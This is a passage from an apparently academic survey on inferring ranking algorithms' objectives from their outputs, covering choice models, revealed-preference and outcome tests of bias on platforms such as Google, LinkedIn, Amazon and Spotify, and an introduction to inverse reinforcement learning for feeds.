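When an investigator estimates a separate score for every item, the comparisons must also link all the items in one connected graph. If the ranker never compares news articles with recipes, the data cannot place the two groups on one scale. For the estimates to be finite, every group of items must also contain an item that loses at least once to an item outside the group. If an item never loses, raising its score always improves the fit, so its estimate grows without limit.

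When scores are computed from features, the model can compare items that never appear in the same list, because a point of accuracy, for example, adds the same amount to the score in every list. But the features have to vary independently. If they are collinear, the data identify only their combined effect. Weights on features that are merely correlated can still be identified, but estimating them precisely takes more data. When the differences in two features have a correlation of 0.95, an investigator needs roughly ten times as many comparisons for the same precision as with uncorrelated features.

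If some set of weights reproduces every observed order without ties, scaling those weights up always makes the orders more probable, so the most probable weights are infinite. Software typically avoids this by stopping early or penalizing large weights, and the sizes of the weights it reports depend on those settings. When a ranker never errs, the investigator can therefore recover only the cone of consistent weights, because there are no error frequencies to narrow it.

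### Assuming less about the noise

The econometrician Charles Manski showed in 1975 and 1985 that an investigator can identify weights without knowing the shape of the noise distribution. His main condition is that the item with the higher score is more likely than not to rank higher, whatever features the two items have. The noise can be larger for some pairs than for others. His maximum-score estimator chooses the weights that put the most pairs in the right order, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

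In return, the data must be richer. The feature differences must vary in every direction, as before, and at least one feature that affects the score must vary continuously, over an unlimited range in the standard theorem, whatever the values of the other features. Unlimited data then identify the weights up to a common factor. The whole-number articles fail this condition, so w = 0.01 and w = 0.09 again cannot be distinguished. On articles A, B and C, the raters with w = 0 and w = 1 both satisfy Manski's main condition, and they fit equally well under the maximum-score method. The method also needs about eight times as much data to halve the typical error, compared with four times for Bradley–Terry.

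An investigator who only wants the order of items may gain little from assuming a specific noise model. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) studied how to find this order from noisy comparisons in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*. They considered models in which the chance that one item beats another is a known increasing function of the difference in their scores. A logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model, and the cumulative normal curve gives an older model by Thurstone. Their algorithm assumes neither. It estimates how often each item beats a randomly chosen opponent and keeps comparing until the differences are clear. As long as no comparison is close to certain, knowing the curve reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. Heckel and colleagues weigh this small gain against the loss of robustness if the assumed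 curve is wrong.

Recovering an objective takes more than the order, and the estimated weights depend heavily on the curve a model uses to convert score differences into win probabilities. Suppose one extra point of accuracy lets an article beat an otherwise identical rival 73 percent of the time, and one extra point of prominence does so 99.9 percent of the time. Prominence then has about seven times the weight of accuracy under the Bradley–Terry model, but about five times under Thurstone's model. The two curves differ at extreme percentages but are so similar in the middle that an investigator would need many comparisons to choose between them.

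### Rankers that do not err

Many rankers, such as credit-rating formulas, are deterministic, so they return the same list whenever they receive the same items. When such a ranker seems to depart from its scores, the investigator has usually left out features it uses, and the apparent noise is their contribution to the ranking.

The models can still apply under this reinterpretation. If the unmeasured features add an amount to each item's score that is independent of the measured features and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, then sorting by the total produces Plackett–Luce probabilities exactly. These probabilities describe variation across items, not across repeated rankings of the same items. Resubmitting A and B would always give the same order, so the investigator needs many different pairs with similar measured features. The size of each weight is relative to the spread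 of the unmeasured features' contribution. If a later study measures one of those features, the noise shrinks and the other weights grow even though the ranker has not changed, so only ratios between weights are comparable across such studies.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose the rater scores only prominence, and an outsider can measure accuracy but not prominence. Accurate articles tend to come from prominent outlets, so the fitted model will give accuracy a positive weight and treat the part of prominence that accuracy doesn't predict as noise. More data of the same kind would make the outsider more confident in this weight, even though the rater gives accuracy no weight. Manski's method has the same problem, because the missing feature systematically favours the more accurate article.

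### Google's results in 2009

*How to Improve Your Google Ranking* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2010) shows how well an investigator can predict Google's rankings with most of the features missing. The researchers collected the top 100 pages for 60 keywords in May 2009, including Linux commands, chemical elements and musical terms. They measured 17 features of each page, while Google claimed to use more than 200. The 17 included the page's PageRank (Google's measure of a page's standing based on the links to it), its age, and how often the keyword appeared in its title.

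They fitted a weighted sum to 15 of the keywords by penalizing each pair of pages it put in the wrong order, with larger penalties for pages far apart in Google's list. One set of weights did not work well, so they used three in turn. The first set cut the 100 pages to 50, the second cut those to 25, and the third picked the top ten. For 78 percent of the 45 test keywords, at least seven of the ten pages were also in Google's top ten, though not necessarily in the same order.

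PageRank had the largest weight, followed by the keyword's appearance in the site's hostname and in the page's title. The leading features had larger weights in the first two rounds than in the last. Su and colleagues took this to mean that other factors matter more near the top. They ended up with three different sets of weights for one search engine because a single weighted sum did not fit.

A similar doubt applies to their test of a rumour that Google was biased against blogs. They added a feature that marked pages with "blog" in the address, title or search snippet, and the predictions improved when it counted against a page, with a weight of up to 0.2. They estimated that one blog post about the rsync command ranked 32nd but would have ranked 8th without the penalty. They concluded that the bias was real, but the result is equally consistent with a penalty on some other trait that blogs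 shared and the 17 features did not capture.

In *How to Improve Your Search Engine Ranking*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that Google may have used click data, which outsiders could not easily measure. They argue that obscure keywords reduce the problem because the pages get few clicks. They had first tried to isolate features by experiment, cloning two existing websites on a new domain and building artificial ones, but Google's crawler visited only about once a week and indexed fewer than 20 pages per domain, so they returned to observation. The 2014 paper adds 90 percent intervals to the weights. These intervals measure how much the estimates vary from trial to trial and don't account for bias from a missing feature.

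The same paper applies the method to Microsoft's Bing, with weaker results. The model found more than half of the top ten results for only 44 percent of the keywords. Adding Google's PageRank scores to the features improved the predictions significantly, even though Bing had no PageRank scores of its own and presumably did not use Google's. Su and colleagues suggest that Bing used a similar analysis of links.

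### A decade of product ratings

A study of commercial product ratings had better conditions because the rating company had stated publicly that its scores were weighted sums of known factors. Chang carried out the work with Cynthia Rudin and staff at the Ford Motor Company, and describes it in *Integer Optimization Methods for Machine Learning* (2012), a doctoral thesis at MIT. The data covered about ten years of ratings on 19 factors. They aimed to recover the formula for one category with 209 products, using a second category with 212 products as auxiliary data. To keep the products confidential, the published lists replace their names with those of Californian wineries.

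Like RankHow, Chang's method uses a yes-or-no variable for each pair of products, but it maximizes the number of correctly ordered pairs instead of minimizing position error. The investigator can give extra credit for pairs whose better product is near the top, and can let the auxiliary category have a limited influence on the weights. Chang compared this exact fitting with approximations that used least-squares regression to predict either the company's scores or the products' ranks, and with two convex methods that replaced the count of wrong pairs with a smooth penalty that is easier to minimize.

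The first test used 200 artificial products with five factors. Each factor matched the score perfectly for some products, ran exactly opposite to it for others and was constant for the rest. Chang expected this design to reveal differences between the methods. After training on half of the products, exact fitting ordered every pair among the top 25 correctly in both the training and test data, while all the other methods ordered about 90 percent of pairs correctly. For the top 60, the gap in the test data was smaller, with 94 percent for exact fitting and 89 to 92 percent for the others.

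For the real ratings, Chang divided the 209 products into four groups and trained on three at a time, testing on the fourth. The table averages the four rounds. "Top pairs" are pairs in which both products belong near the top of their subcategory, and the test figures include only pairs with at least one new product. The whole experiment took about 163 hours of computing.

| Method | Top pairs correct, training | Top pairs correct, test | All pairs correct, test |
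|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integer fitting | 83.6% | 84.0% | 91.4% |
| Convex penalty, first version | 79.7% | 82.0% | 91.9% |
| Convex penalty, second version | 79.2% | 81.4% | 91.7% |
| Least squares on the company's scores | 76.7% | 79.4% | 91.8% |
| Least squares on rank among all training products | 79.2% | 79.8% | 91.3% |
| Least squares on rank within the subcategory | 75.2% | 81.1% | 83.0% |

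Chang considers the top pairs the most important measure and finds that exact fitting has a clear advantage on them. The training results support this, but there are too few test data to settle it. Exact fitting's test score ranged from 78 to 97 percent between rounds, while the best and worst methods were only five points apart. In one round, the method with the worst training score for top pairs had the best test score. The reported fractions are consistent with test sets of 42, 88, 45 and 30 top pairs. If those are the true counts, exact fitting got 168 of 205 pairs right and the better convex method got 164. When all pairs are counted, three of the approximations did slightly better than exact fitting.

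In every round, the selection procedure gave no extra credit for the top of the list. The exact method therefore counted correct pairs equally within each category, which is Manski's maximum-score criterion supplemented with data from the auxiliary products. It still misordered about 6 percent of the training pairs, even though the company used a weighted sum. One likely reason is that the researchers had only rounded values for most factors, so products that looked identical to them could differ in the company's files. The auxiliary category, which had its own formula, may also have pulled the weights away from the best fit.

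The results show how well the fitted formulas predict, but not how precisely the data determine the 19 weights. The research team left estimating that uncertainty to future work. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell whether a small weight means that the company gives a factor little credit or that the data contain little information about that factor's weight. Resampling the products and refitting is a common way to get margins of error, but it is unreliable for maximum-score estimates.

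The omission matters because the purpose was to decide which product improvements to pay for. Chang illustrates this step with an invented digital camera and a known formula, in which photo quality has a weight of 4.34 and video quality 2.93. With 7 dollars to spend per camera, the best choice is a better lens, which adds half a point of photo quality and a point of video quality and raises the score by 5.1. If an investigator had to estimate the formula from cameras whose photo and video quality always rose and fell together, weights of 6.27 and 1.00 would fit the rankings just as well, since they have the same sum. But with those weights, the best use of the 7 dollars would be two extra megapixels and a larger battery.

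## Revealed-preference tests on ranked lists

Every method so far assumes that the ranker sorts by a score. When no weights fit, as with the votes on basketball players, the investigator may have chosen the wrong features or formula, or there may be no score. Revealed-preference theory, a branch of economics, can be used to check whether a score exists without knowing any features. Economists have also devised tests for specific objectives, such as sales or job applications, that compare a ranking with what happened afterwards.

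### From budgets to candidate sets

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could learn people's preferences from their purchases. If a shopper buys basket X when she could have afforded basket Y, she likes X at least as much as Y. If Y would have left her with money to spare, she must like X strictly more, since she could have bought Y and something else.

Suppose bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and a shopper buys one loaf and two cheeses for 5. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two loaves and one cheese, again for 5. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only 4. Her choices therefore reveal a strict preference for each basket over the other, which no fixed preference can explain. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out all loops with at least one strict step, including longer ones that run from X to Y to Z and back to X.

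Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this axiom is all there is to test. A finite set of purchases obeys it if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best one affordable. ("Concave" means, roughly, that extra goods bring diminishing returns.) An equivalent condition is that there are numbers u and positive numbers λ, one of each per purchase, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

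u_i − u_j ≤ λ_j × p_j·(x_i − x_j)

Here x_i is the basket bought in purchase i, p_j is the list of prices at purchase j, u is the utility of a basket and λ_j is the value of an extra unit of money at purchase j. The utility of basket i can exceed that of basket j by at most the value of the extra money basket i would have cost at purchase j. These inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can check whether they have a solution and, if they do, produce a utility function that fits the purchases, though usually one of many.

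A ranker's set of candidate items corresponds to a consumer's budget. A ranker that receives A, B and C and returns them in that order has chosen A when B and C were available, then B when C was. If the ranker never gives two items the same score, a single set of item scores can explain all the lists if and only if the relation "placed above" has no cycles across them. A cycle such as A above B, B above C and C above A would require A's score to be higher than itself. If there is no cycle, at least one item never appears below another. Giving that item the highest score, removing it and repeating with the remaining items, with a lower score each time, produces scores that fit every list.

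The condition about ties matters because, if the ranker orders tied items at random, equal scores for every item fit any lists, just as weights of zero did. A fixed rule for ties, such as Chen and Jagadish's use of item numbers, avoids this problem because it also produces no cycles.

A ranker can pass this test without using a weighted sum. The voters' ranking of basketball players is a single list, so it can't contain a cycle and some score reproduces it, although no weighted sum of the eight statistics does. The score that the investigator constructs is only a table of scores for the listed items, so it can't rank new ones. The rankings also determine only the order of the scores. If the ranker plans ahead, even more reward functions fit, because potential shaping changes rewards without changing the best plan.

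A ranker can fail the test only if its lists overlap. Two lists that share fewer than two items cannot contradict each other. On a search engine, a page's score also depends on the query and perhaps on the user, so the test can only compare lists produced for the same query and user. If every list is for a different query, the ranker passes regardless of how it orders the pages.

Errors can also cause cycles. If a rater compares three articles with scores of 2, 1 and 0, judging each pair separately with Bradley–Terry errors, its three answers will form a cycle about 13 percent of the time, even though they are based on fixed scores. For a noisy ranker, the investigator therefore has to test whether cycles occur more often than the noise model predicts.

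### When adding an item reverses two others

Two lists are enough to form a cycle if adding an item reverses the order of two others. Suppose a news feed has article J, about an election, with a relevance score of 8, and article K, about a flood, with a score of 7. It publishes J, K. Then article L arrives, also about the election, with a score of 9, and the feed publishes L, K, J. Adding L moved J from above K to below it, so scoring each article separately cannot produce both lists.

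An objective for the whole list can. Suppose the feed maximizes the sum of relevance times attention, with attention of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for the three places as before, but an article loses a quarter of its relevance if another on the same topic ranks above it. With only J and K, the order J, K scores 8 + 3.5 = 11.5 and K, J scores 11. With all three articles, the values are as follows.

| Order | Calculation | Value |
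|---|---|---|
| L, K, J | 9 + 7/2 + 6/4 | 14.00 |
| L, J, K | 9 + 6/2 + 7/4 | 13.75 |
| J, K, L | 8 + 7/2 + 6.75/4 | 13.19 |
| J, L, K | 8 + 6.75/2 + 7/4 | 13.13 |
| K, L, J | 7 + 9/2 + 6/4 | 13.00 |
| K, J, L | 7 + 8/2 + 6.75/4 | 12.69 |

The feed's rankings are consistent with an objective that favours variety, similar to the step in X's code that lowers a post's score when its author already appears in the list.

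But a list-level objective can explain almost anything. An investigator could give the value 1 to every list the ranker has published and 0 to every other order of the same items. This fits all the data unless the ranker has returned two different lists for one set of candidates, but it predicts nothing. The penalty for repeated topics makes a testable prediction, that a third article about sport would leave J above K.

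A ranker may also reverse the order of two items when a third is added, even if it does not reward variety. Suppose it gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and prominence 0.4, after rescaling each feature so that the lowest value in the list counts as 0 and the highest as 10. Article M has an accuracy of 9 and a prominence of 5, and article N has 7 and 8. On their own, M scores 6 and N scores 4. Adding a third article with an accuracy of 0 and a prominence of 6, which ranks last, widens the accuracy range, so N's accuracy now counts as 7.8 instead of 0. N's score rises to 8.7 while M's stays at 6, so N now ranks above M.

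An objective that depends on the whole list can produce nearly the same rankings as one that scores each item separately. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, consider a shop whose customers each buy one product or nothing. Moving a product up the list increases its sales, partly by taking sales from other products, so each product's revenue depends on where all the others are. Even so, sorting by the item-level score price × e^δ, where δ is a product's appeal to customers apart from its position, comes very close to maximizing revenue. When Reimers and Waldfogel swapped neighbouring products in lists sorted this way, revenue rose in only 0.16 percent of cases, and by no more than 0.001 percent. An absence of cycles is therefore weak evidence that the ranker values each item separately.

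### Testing a named objective by its outcomes

The cycle test shows whether some score could have produced the lists. An investigator who suspects a particular objective can also test for it using records of how the ranked items turned out. The economist Gary Becker introduced this use of outcomes in 1957 as a test of discrimination. If a lender holds one group of borrowers to a higher standard than another, the borrowers it barely accepts from that group should repay more often than those it barely accepts from the other.

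Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, extended this test from yes-or-no decisions to rankings. For each list, an auditor sees the group and the later outcome of the candidate in each place, but none of the features the ranker used. Write Y_(r) for the outcome of the candidate in place r. The ranker is unbiased if it chooses the order that maximizes the expected value, given all it knows, of

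w_1 Y_(1) + w_2 Y_(2) + w_3 Y_(3) + …

where the weights w are positive and fall from the top of the list to the bottom. This is the article rater's attention-weighted sum with outcomes in place of scores, so an unbiased ranker sorts by expected outcome. A biased ranker might instead subtract some amount τ from the outcome of everyone in one group. An algorithm can do this without any hostility if its training data understate that group's outcomes.

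The test follows from imagining a swap. Take all the lists with a certain pattern of groups, g, such as a woman in place a and a man in a lower place b. The ranker knew the groups and its own order, so it could have exchanged these two candidates whenever the pattern came up. Doing so would have lowered the objective by

P(g) × (w_a − w_b) × E[Y_(a) − Y_(b) | g]

where P(g) is the share of lists with the pattern. If the ranker was already doing the best it could, this loss can't be negative. Both P(g) and w_a − w_b are positive, so

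E[Y_(a) − Y_(b) | g] ≥ 0

Statisticians call such a condition a moment inequality, since a moment is a kind of average. If the ranker is maximizing the objective, a lower candidate may do better in a single list by luck, but not on average across all lists with the same pattern. Suppose that when a woman comes first and a man second, 30 percent of the women and 34 percent of the men get the job. With weights of 1 for the first position and 0.63 for the second, swapping them would raise the objective by 0.37 × 0.04, or about 0.015 per list, so the ranker was not maximizing successful hires. As with the constraints on weights, comparing neighbouring candidates is enough.

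Roth and colleagues prove that these inequalities are the only testable implications of unbiased ranking for an auditor with such data. The proof constructs an explanation without bias for any data that satisfy them. Suppose the ranker's private information consisted only of which pattern of groups would turn out to be appropriate for each list. The expected outcome for the candidate in each place would then be the average outcome in that place under that pattern. The inequalities guarantee that these averages never rise from top to bottom, so the published order would be the best available. Ruling out this explanation requires more data, such as some of the candidates' features, which would let the auditor apply the inequalities separately to candidates who share them.

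Outcomes often depend on position, since people click more on what they see first. If being in position a instead of position b multiplies a candidate's outcome by 1 + γ, the auditor multiplies Y_(b) by the same factor before comparing the two outcomes. The auditor needs to know γ, which usually comes from an experiment that shuffles the order.

Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJobs, a now-retired algorithm that LinkedIn used to decide which members to notify about a job. It scored members on how likely they were to apply and to attract a recruiter's attention. InstaJobs did not publish rankings, so for each of roughly 193,000 jobs, the researchers made one by sorting the notified members and keeping the top 11. Nobody saw these lists, so a member's position in a list could not affect the outcomes. The researchers could also check their answer against the algorithm's scores.

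A list of 30 candidates from two groups can have about a billion gender patterns, so the analysis used only the genders of the two neighbours in each comparison. When a woman ranked immediately above a man, the man did better on average at all ten places, and the difference was statistically significant at eight of them. When a man ranked immediately above a woman, he did better at every place. A joint test rejected unbiased ranking (p < 0.01). Men also had better outcomes than women with the same score, which confirmed the result.

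This shows that InstaJobs did not maximize its stated outcome as well as a ranker that used gender could have. It doesn't show that anyone at LinkedIn wanted to favour women, because a ranker with poor forecasts or a different aim can fail the test in the same way. The derivation also assumes that the ranker receives each candidate's group as an input, so an algorithm that doesn't receive gender could fail even if it makes the best possible use of the inputs it has.

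### Marginal and average candidates

Passing the test is less informative than failing it. Bias affects the order of two candidates only when they are close, and an auditor can't see which pairs were close. The inequalities compare averages over all pairs, most of which may not have been close, so a biased ranker can still pass.

In an extreme case, every list contains one man and one woman, and outcomes have the same distribution in both groups. A ranker that always put the man first would pass the test, because the average difference in outcomes between first and second place would be zero. A ranker that had no information about the candidates and settled every tie in favour of men would produce the same data.

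Roth and colleagues reply that the problem shrinks as lists get longer, because neighbours become more alike. If candidates' expected outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours differ on average by about a third in a list of two, a twelfth in a list of 11 and a hundredth in a list of 99. A ranker that deducted 0.05 from every woman's expected outcome would probably pass the test with 11 candidates but fail it with 99. A ranker that put all the men first and ordered each group by merit would fail badly in a long list, because the weakest man would be directly above the strongest woman.

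A simpler outcome test compares two groups at the same rank instead of at neighbouring ranks, but it can indicate bias where there is none, because marginal items differ from average ones. Suppose a shop always ranks two products by expected sales. Its own product sells either 10 or 4 units, and a rival product always sells 5. The shop's product therefore sells 10 units when ranked first and 4 when ranked second, while the rival sells 5 at either rank. Averaged over both ranks, the shop's product sells two units more than the rival, which suggests bias against the shop's product even though the shop ranks only by expected sales. The inequalities for neighbours correctly indicate no bias, because the product ranked first always sells more. Equal-rank comparisons are safer when lists are long and come from similar pools of items, because a given rank then corresponds to nearly the same score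 in every list.

### Two tests of platform bias

Much of the demand for such tests comes from competition law. The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings, but doesn't settle what rank those products would otherwise deserve. Reimers and Waldfogel answer this by naming a family of acceptable objectives. They suppose that a platform sorts products by

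κ₁ × ln(price) + κ₂ × δ + ψ × (1 if the platform favours the product, 0 if not)

When κ₁ = 0 and ψ = 0, the ranking is the best one for consumers. When κ₁ = κ₂ and ψ = 0, it comes close to maximizing sellers' revenue. Values of κ₁ between 0 and κ₂ balance the two interests. A platform is biased if ψ is not zero, because its ranking then gives up value that consumers or sellers could have had.

Researchers more commonly estimate ψ by conditioning on observables, which means regressing products' ranks on their measured features and an indicator for the platform's own products. If the platform's products rank higher than other products with the same measured features, the researcher infers bias. But customers may like the platform's products for reasons the researcher hasn't measured, and a ranker that served only customers would then place those products higher too. The same objection applied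 to Google's supposed penalty on blogs.

Outcome tests do not require measuring product features. Two products at the same position should have nearly the same ranking index. If the platform adds a bonus of ψ to the index of its own products, they must therefore be less appealing than other products at that position by ψ/κ₂, after adjusting for price, where κ₂ is the index's weight on appeal. This difference can be estimated from sales, provided that a better position raises sales by the same proportion for both groups.

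Reimers and Waldfogel compared the two tests on artificial data. Sales depended on a feature X that the researcher could see, a feature Z that only the platform could see, and luck. The correlation between Z and the variable that determined which products the platform owned ranged from −0.75 to 0.75. The platform's bonus for its own products ranged from −100 to 100 units of sales, where 75 is about one standard deviation. They simulated 200 markets with 50 products each, 500 times for every combination of bonus and correlation.

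Conditioning on observables gave the right answer in 78 percent of runs, and the outcome test in 98 percent. When there was no bias, conditioning on observables was right only 13 percent of the time. When the bias was a third of a standard deviation, it found significant bias in the wrong direction in 28.6 percent of runs. The outcome test's only errors were failures to detect small biases. When the researcher could see Z, most of the errors from conditioning on observables disappeared, but a version that used the logarithm of rank was still right only 34 percent of the time when there was no bias.

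The rankings alone were not enough in these simulations because two different cases gave the platform's products the same average rank of 14. In one, the platform gave them a bonus of 75 and they were otherwise ordinary. In the other, it gave them no bonus, but Z had a correlation of 0.75 with ownership. Sales figures distinguish the two cases. However, the 98 percent result comes from favourable conditions, because the simulated platform ranked by expected sales apart from its bonus, and position affected all products equally.

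On real platforms the two tests disagreed about the size of the bias and once about its direction.

| Group | Rank compared with similar items | Outcome at the same rank | Bias implied by outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own e-books | 5.2 places better | Half the sales | Strongly in favour |
| Chain hotels on Expedia | 0.6 places worse | 0.8 percentage points more likely to sell a booking | 1.8 places against |
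| Major-label songs on Spotify | 1.2 places better | More streams | 4.2 places against |

The Amazon data cover 76 days of Kindle Daily Deals in 2022, a page that promotes about 50 e-books a day. Books that Amazon published had an average rank of 17.5, against 26.5 for the rest, but sold an average of 64 copies over the two days studied, against 139. According to the outcome test, any of Amazon's books in second place or lower belonged at the very bottom. Under the full model, their average rank should have been 41.1. But the sales figures are estimated from Amazon's bestseller ranks and may not count Kindle Unlimited borrowing correctly. Nearly all of Amazon's own books are available through Kindle Unlimited and only some of the others are, so a miscount could look like bias. A test for cycles would have had little data from this page, since only about a fifth of the titles appeared more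 than once.

Expedia owns no hotels, so Reimers and Waldfogel looked for bias for or against chains. Expedia had released data on 399,342 searches from 2013 and had randomly shuffled the hotels in 121,545 of them, which let the researchers measure the effect of a hotel's position directly. Both tests found a small bias against chains. The data over-represent searches that ended in a booking, which make up 92 percent of the unshuffled searches, and this may distort the estimates.

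Reimers and Waldfogel also recovered the platforms' balance between consumers and sellers by fitting the index with a rank-ordered logit (the Plackett–Luce model). The coefficients in the 2023 version of the paper give a ratio κ₁/κ₂ of about 0.2 for Amazon and 0.66 for Expedia, where 0 would mean ranking for consumers alone and 1 would mean ranking for revenue. Without its bias, Amazon's ranking would achieve 98.9 percent of the highest possible benefit to consumers and 90.2 percent of the highest possible revenue. The bias cost consumers 3.3 percent and sellers 5.3 percent. Reimers and Waldfogel present these figures as illustrations of the method more than as findings about the companies. The figures depend on the demand model behind δ and on the assumption that the platform's objective belongs to the family.

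Reimers and Waldfogel cite a study by Waldfogel in which Amazon-brand products fell ten places in search rankings after the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" in September 2023, though the products' relative prices stayed the same. An unmeasured appeal to customers would not explain this sudden fall if that appeal was constant.

In *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt (2026) supports outcome tests where researchers can estimate the causal effects of rank, because such tests capture the right comparison, between where a platform ranks its own item and where it ranks a third party's item that consumers find equally attractive.

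### Curators' weights on Spotify

The Spotify result, in which the two tests point in opposite directions, comes from data that Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel had analysed in more detail in *Playlisting Favorites* (2021). Every week, Spotify's staff in each country choose and rank 50 new songs for a playlist called New Music Friday. The study used the top 20 places in 26 countries from April to December 2017, a total of 14,747 entries and 5,736 songs. Major record labels owned part of Spotify, so independent labels feared that the playlists would favour the majors.

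The model assumes that a song's streams equal its likeability times the exposure its position on the list provides. A curator who wanted the most streams would therefore sort the chosen songs by likeability. The curator may have a different objective when choosing the songs. Aguiar and colleagues note that a curator may see the 50 songs as a bundle and include only one track from a popular new album, even if other tracks on it are more likeable than songs that made the list. Their test therefore covers only the order of songs already chosen.

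The first step was to show that curators rank for streams at all. More than 80 percent of the songs in first place reached a country's daily top 200, compared with about half in fifth place and a quarter in tenth. Songs in higher places also get more exposure, but earlier research had attributed only about half of the pattern to this effect. Artists in higher places also had more streams the year before, which the current week's playlist could not have caused.

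At equal rank, songs from independent labels had fewer streams than songs from major labels, so the outcome test indicates a bias in favour of independents, worth about two places. Songs by women had an advantage of 1.4 places, mainly outside the top ten. When conditioning on observables was used instead, independent songs ranked about one place lower than their features warranted. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate the bias towards independents at 4.2 places rather than two, largely because they remove the effect of place on streams before converting streams into places. If half of the decline in streams from one place to the next is due to exposure, only the other half reflects the curator's judgement, so the same gap in streams corresponds to twice as many places.

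To express the bias as an objective, suppose a curator counts each stream of an independent song as ψ streams of a major-label song. If independent songs in second place average 60,000 streams and major-label songs in third place average 75,000, the curator's order makes sense only if ψ is above 75/60, or 1.25. If major-label songs in first place average 120,000, then ψ must be below 120/60, or 2, since otherwise the independent song would have come first. In general,

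s(M, r + 1) / s(I, r) < ψ < s(M, r) / s(I, r + 1)

where s(M, r) is the average success of major-label songs in place r and s(I, r) that of independent ones. These limits are wider than necessary because higher places bring extra streams by themselves.

The value of ψ that came closest to satisfying all the limits was between 1.40 and 1.45 for independent labels, and between 1.08 and 1.17 for women relative to men. Aguiar and colleagues describe the first range as 40 to 45 percent more weight on independent songs. But they measured success by the share of songs reaching the top 200 or by the logarithm of streams, so these weights don't apply directly to stream counts.

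The main objection is that major labels may promote their songs more after the playlist appears, which would raise their streams at any given rank. Aguiar and colleagues therefore repeated the test with streams from the first week only, before success on the list could lead to further promotion, and got nearly identical results. They also controlled for the followers of other playlists that carried each song, and the gap remained large. Advertising and radio play outside Spotify could still contribute to the gap. A curator has no reason to move a song up for streams it would get at any rank, so a curator who ignored those streams could look biased while maximizing the streams that the playlist itself generates.

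ψ also doesn't show why curators would favour independents. If independent streams cost Spotify less, a curator who counted all streams equally and subtracted their cost could produce the same rankings. Aguiar and colleagues suggest two other motives: answering public criticism and weakening the major labels before royalty negotiations. A 2024 follow-up, *Platform Power Struggle* by Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, found that independent labels' share of new-music promotion rose from 38 percent in late 2017 to 55 percent by early 2020. This shift partly explains why the major labels' share of royalties reportedly fell over the same period. That fall would help Spotify in negotiations, but it would also have happened if Spotify had only been responding to its critics.

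## Inverse reinforcement learning for rankers that plan ahead

If Spotify favoured independent labels to weaken the majors before royalty negotiations, the benefit would have come months later, not in that week's streams. An outcome test measures only immediate results, so it would flag such a ranking as biased even if it served Spotify's objective well. A ranker with delayed aims needs a sequential model, in which each list brings an immediate reward and also changes the circumstances of the next choice. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the rewards behind a series of such choices.

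### A feed as a series of decisions

Social media feeds may need such a model because the list shown today can affect whom the user follows and whether the user comes back, and the feed uses the user's reactions to predict later ones. A feed that maximizes engagement over a year may therefore show a list that isn't the most engaging one today.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys its use in machine learning and in dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics. For a feed, the model has the following parts.

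| Term | Meaning for a feed |
|---|---|
| State, s | Everything that affects the choice and its results, such as the user's habits and the posts available |
| Action, a | The list that the feed shows |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, s′, given the current state and list |
| Reward, R | What the feed gains at this step |
| Policy, π | The rule that gives each state a list, or a probability for every possible list |
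| Discount factor, γ | How much a reward counts one step later, as a fraction of its value now |

The ranker's objective is the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, where R₀ is the current reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size. At γ = 0, only the current list matters.

Suppose a feed with discount factor γ = 0.9 can show a calm user either an informative list or a provocative one. The informative list earns 1 and leaves the user calm. The provocative list earns 0 and makes the user hooked, and a hooked user earns the feed 2 at every step from then on. A hooked user is therefore worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Showing a calm user the provocative list now is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, while showing the informative list now and the provocative list at the next step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so the feed shows the provocative list now.

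A short-sighted ranker whose immediate rewards are 17.2 for the informative list and 18 for the provocative one does the same. This ranker is rewarded for provocation itself, whereas the planner benefits from provocation only because it hooks the user. Suppose a redesign of the app stops provocation from hooking users, so both lists leave the user calm. For the planner, always showing the informative list is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and showing the provocative list once first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

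| | Before the redesign: inform, provoke | After the redesign: inform, provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that re-optimizes | 17.2, 18: provokes | 10, 9: informs |
| Short-sighted ranker | 17.2, 18: provokes | 17.2, 18: provokes |

Real feeds could resemble the short-sighted ranker even if their operators care about the future. Twitter's engineers adjusted its weights to optimize platform metrics. If those metrics included long-term use, the weights could already reflect future effects, as 17.2 and 18 do. The weights would stay the same after a redesign until somebody adjusted them again, so we can't infer whether a trained ranker re-optimizes from what it was trained to achieve.

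### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning in 2000 with a condition for a reward to make an observed policy optimal. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, P_π for the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a for the same table if the ranker always showed list a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every a,

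(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state, where I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the observed policy. The condition therefore requires the ranker's chosen list to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other list would. It is linear in R, so the consistent rewards form a convex cone, as consistent weights do. For a feed that provokes calm users, the condition only requires a hooked user to earn at least as much per step as a calm one.

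If the reward can also depend on the list, the comparison must include what each list earns immediately. Let x be the reward for informing, y the reward for provoking and z the reward per step from a hooked user. Provoking is worth y + 9z, and it is optimal when

y + 9z ≥ 10x

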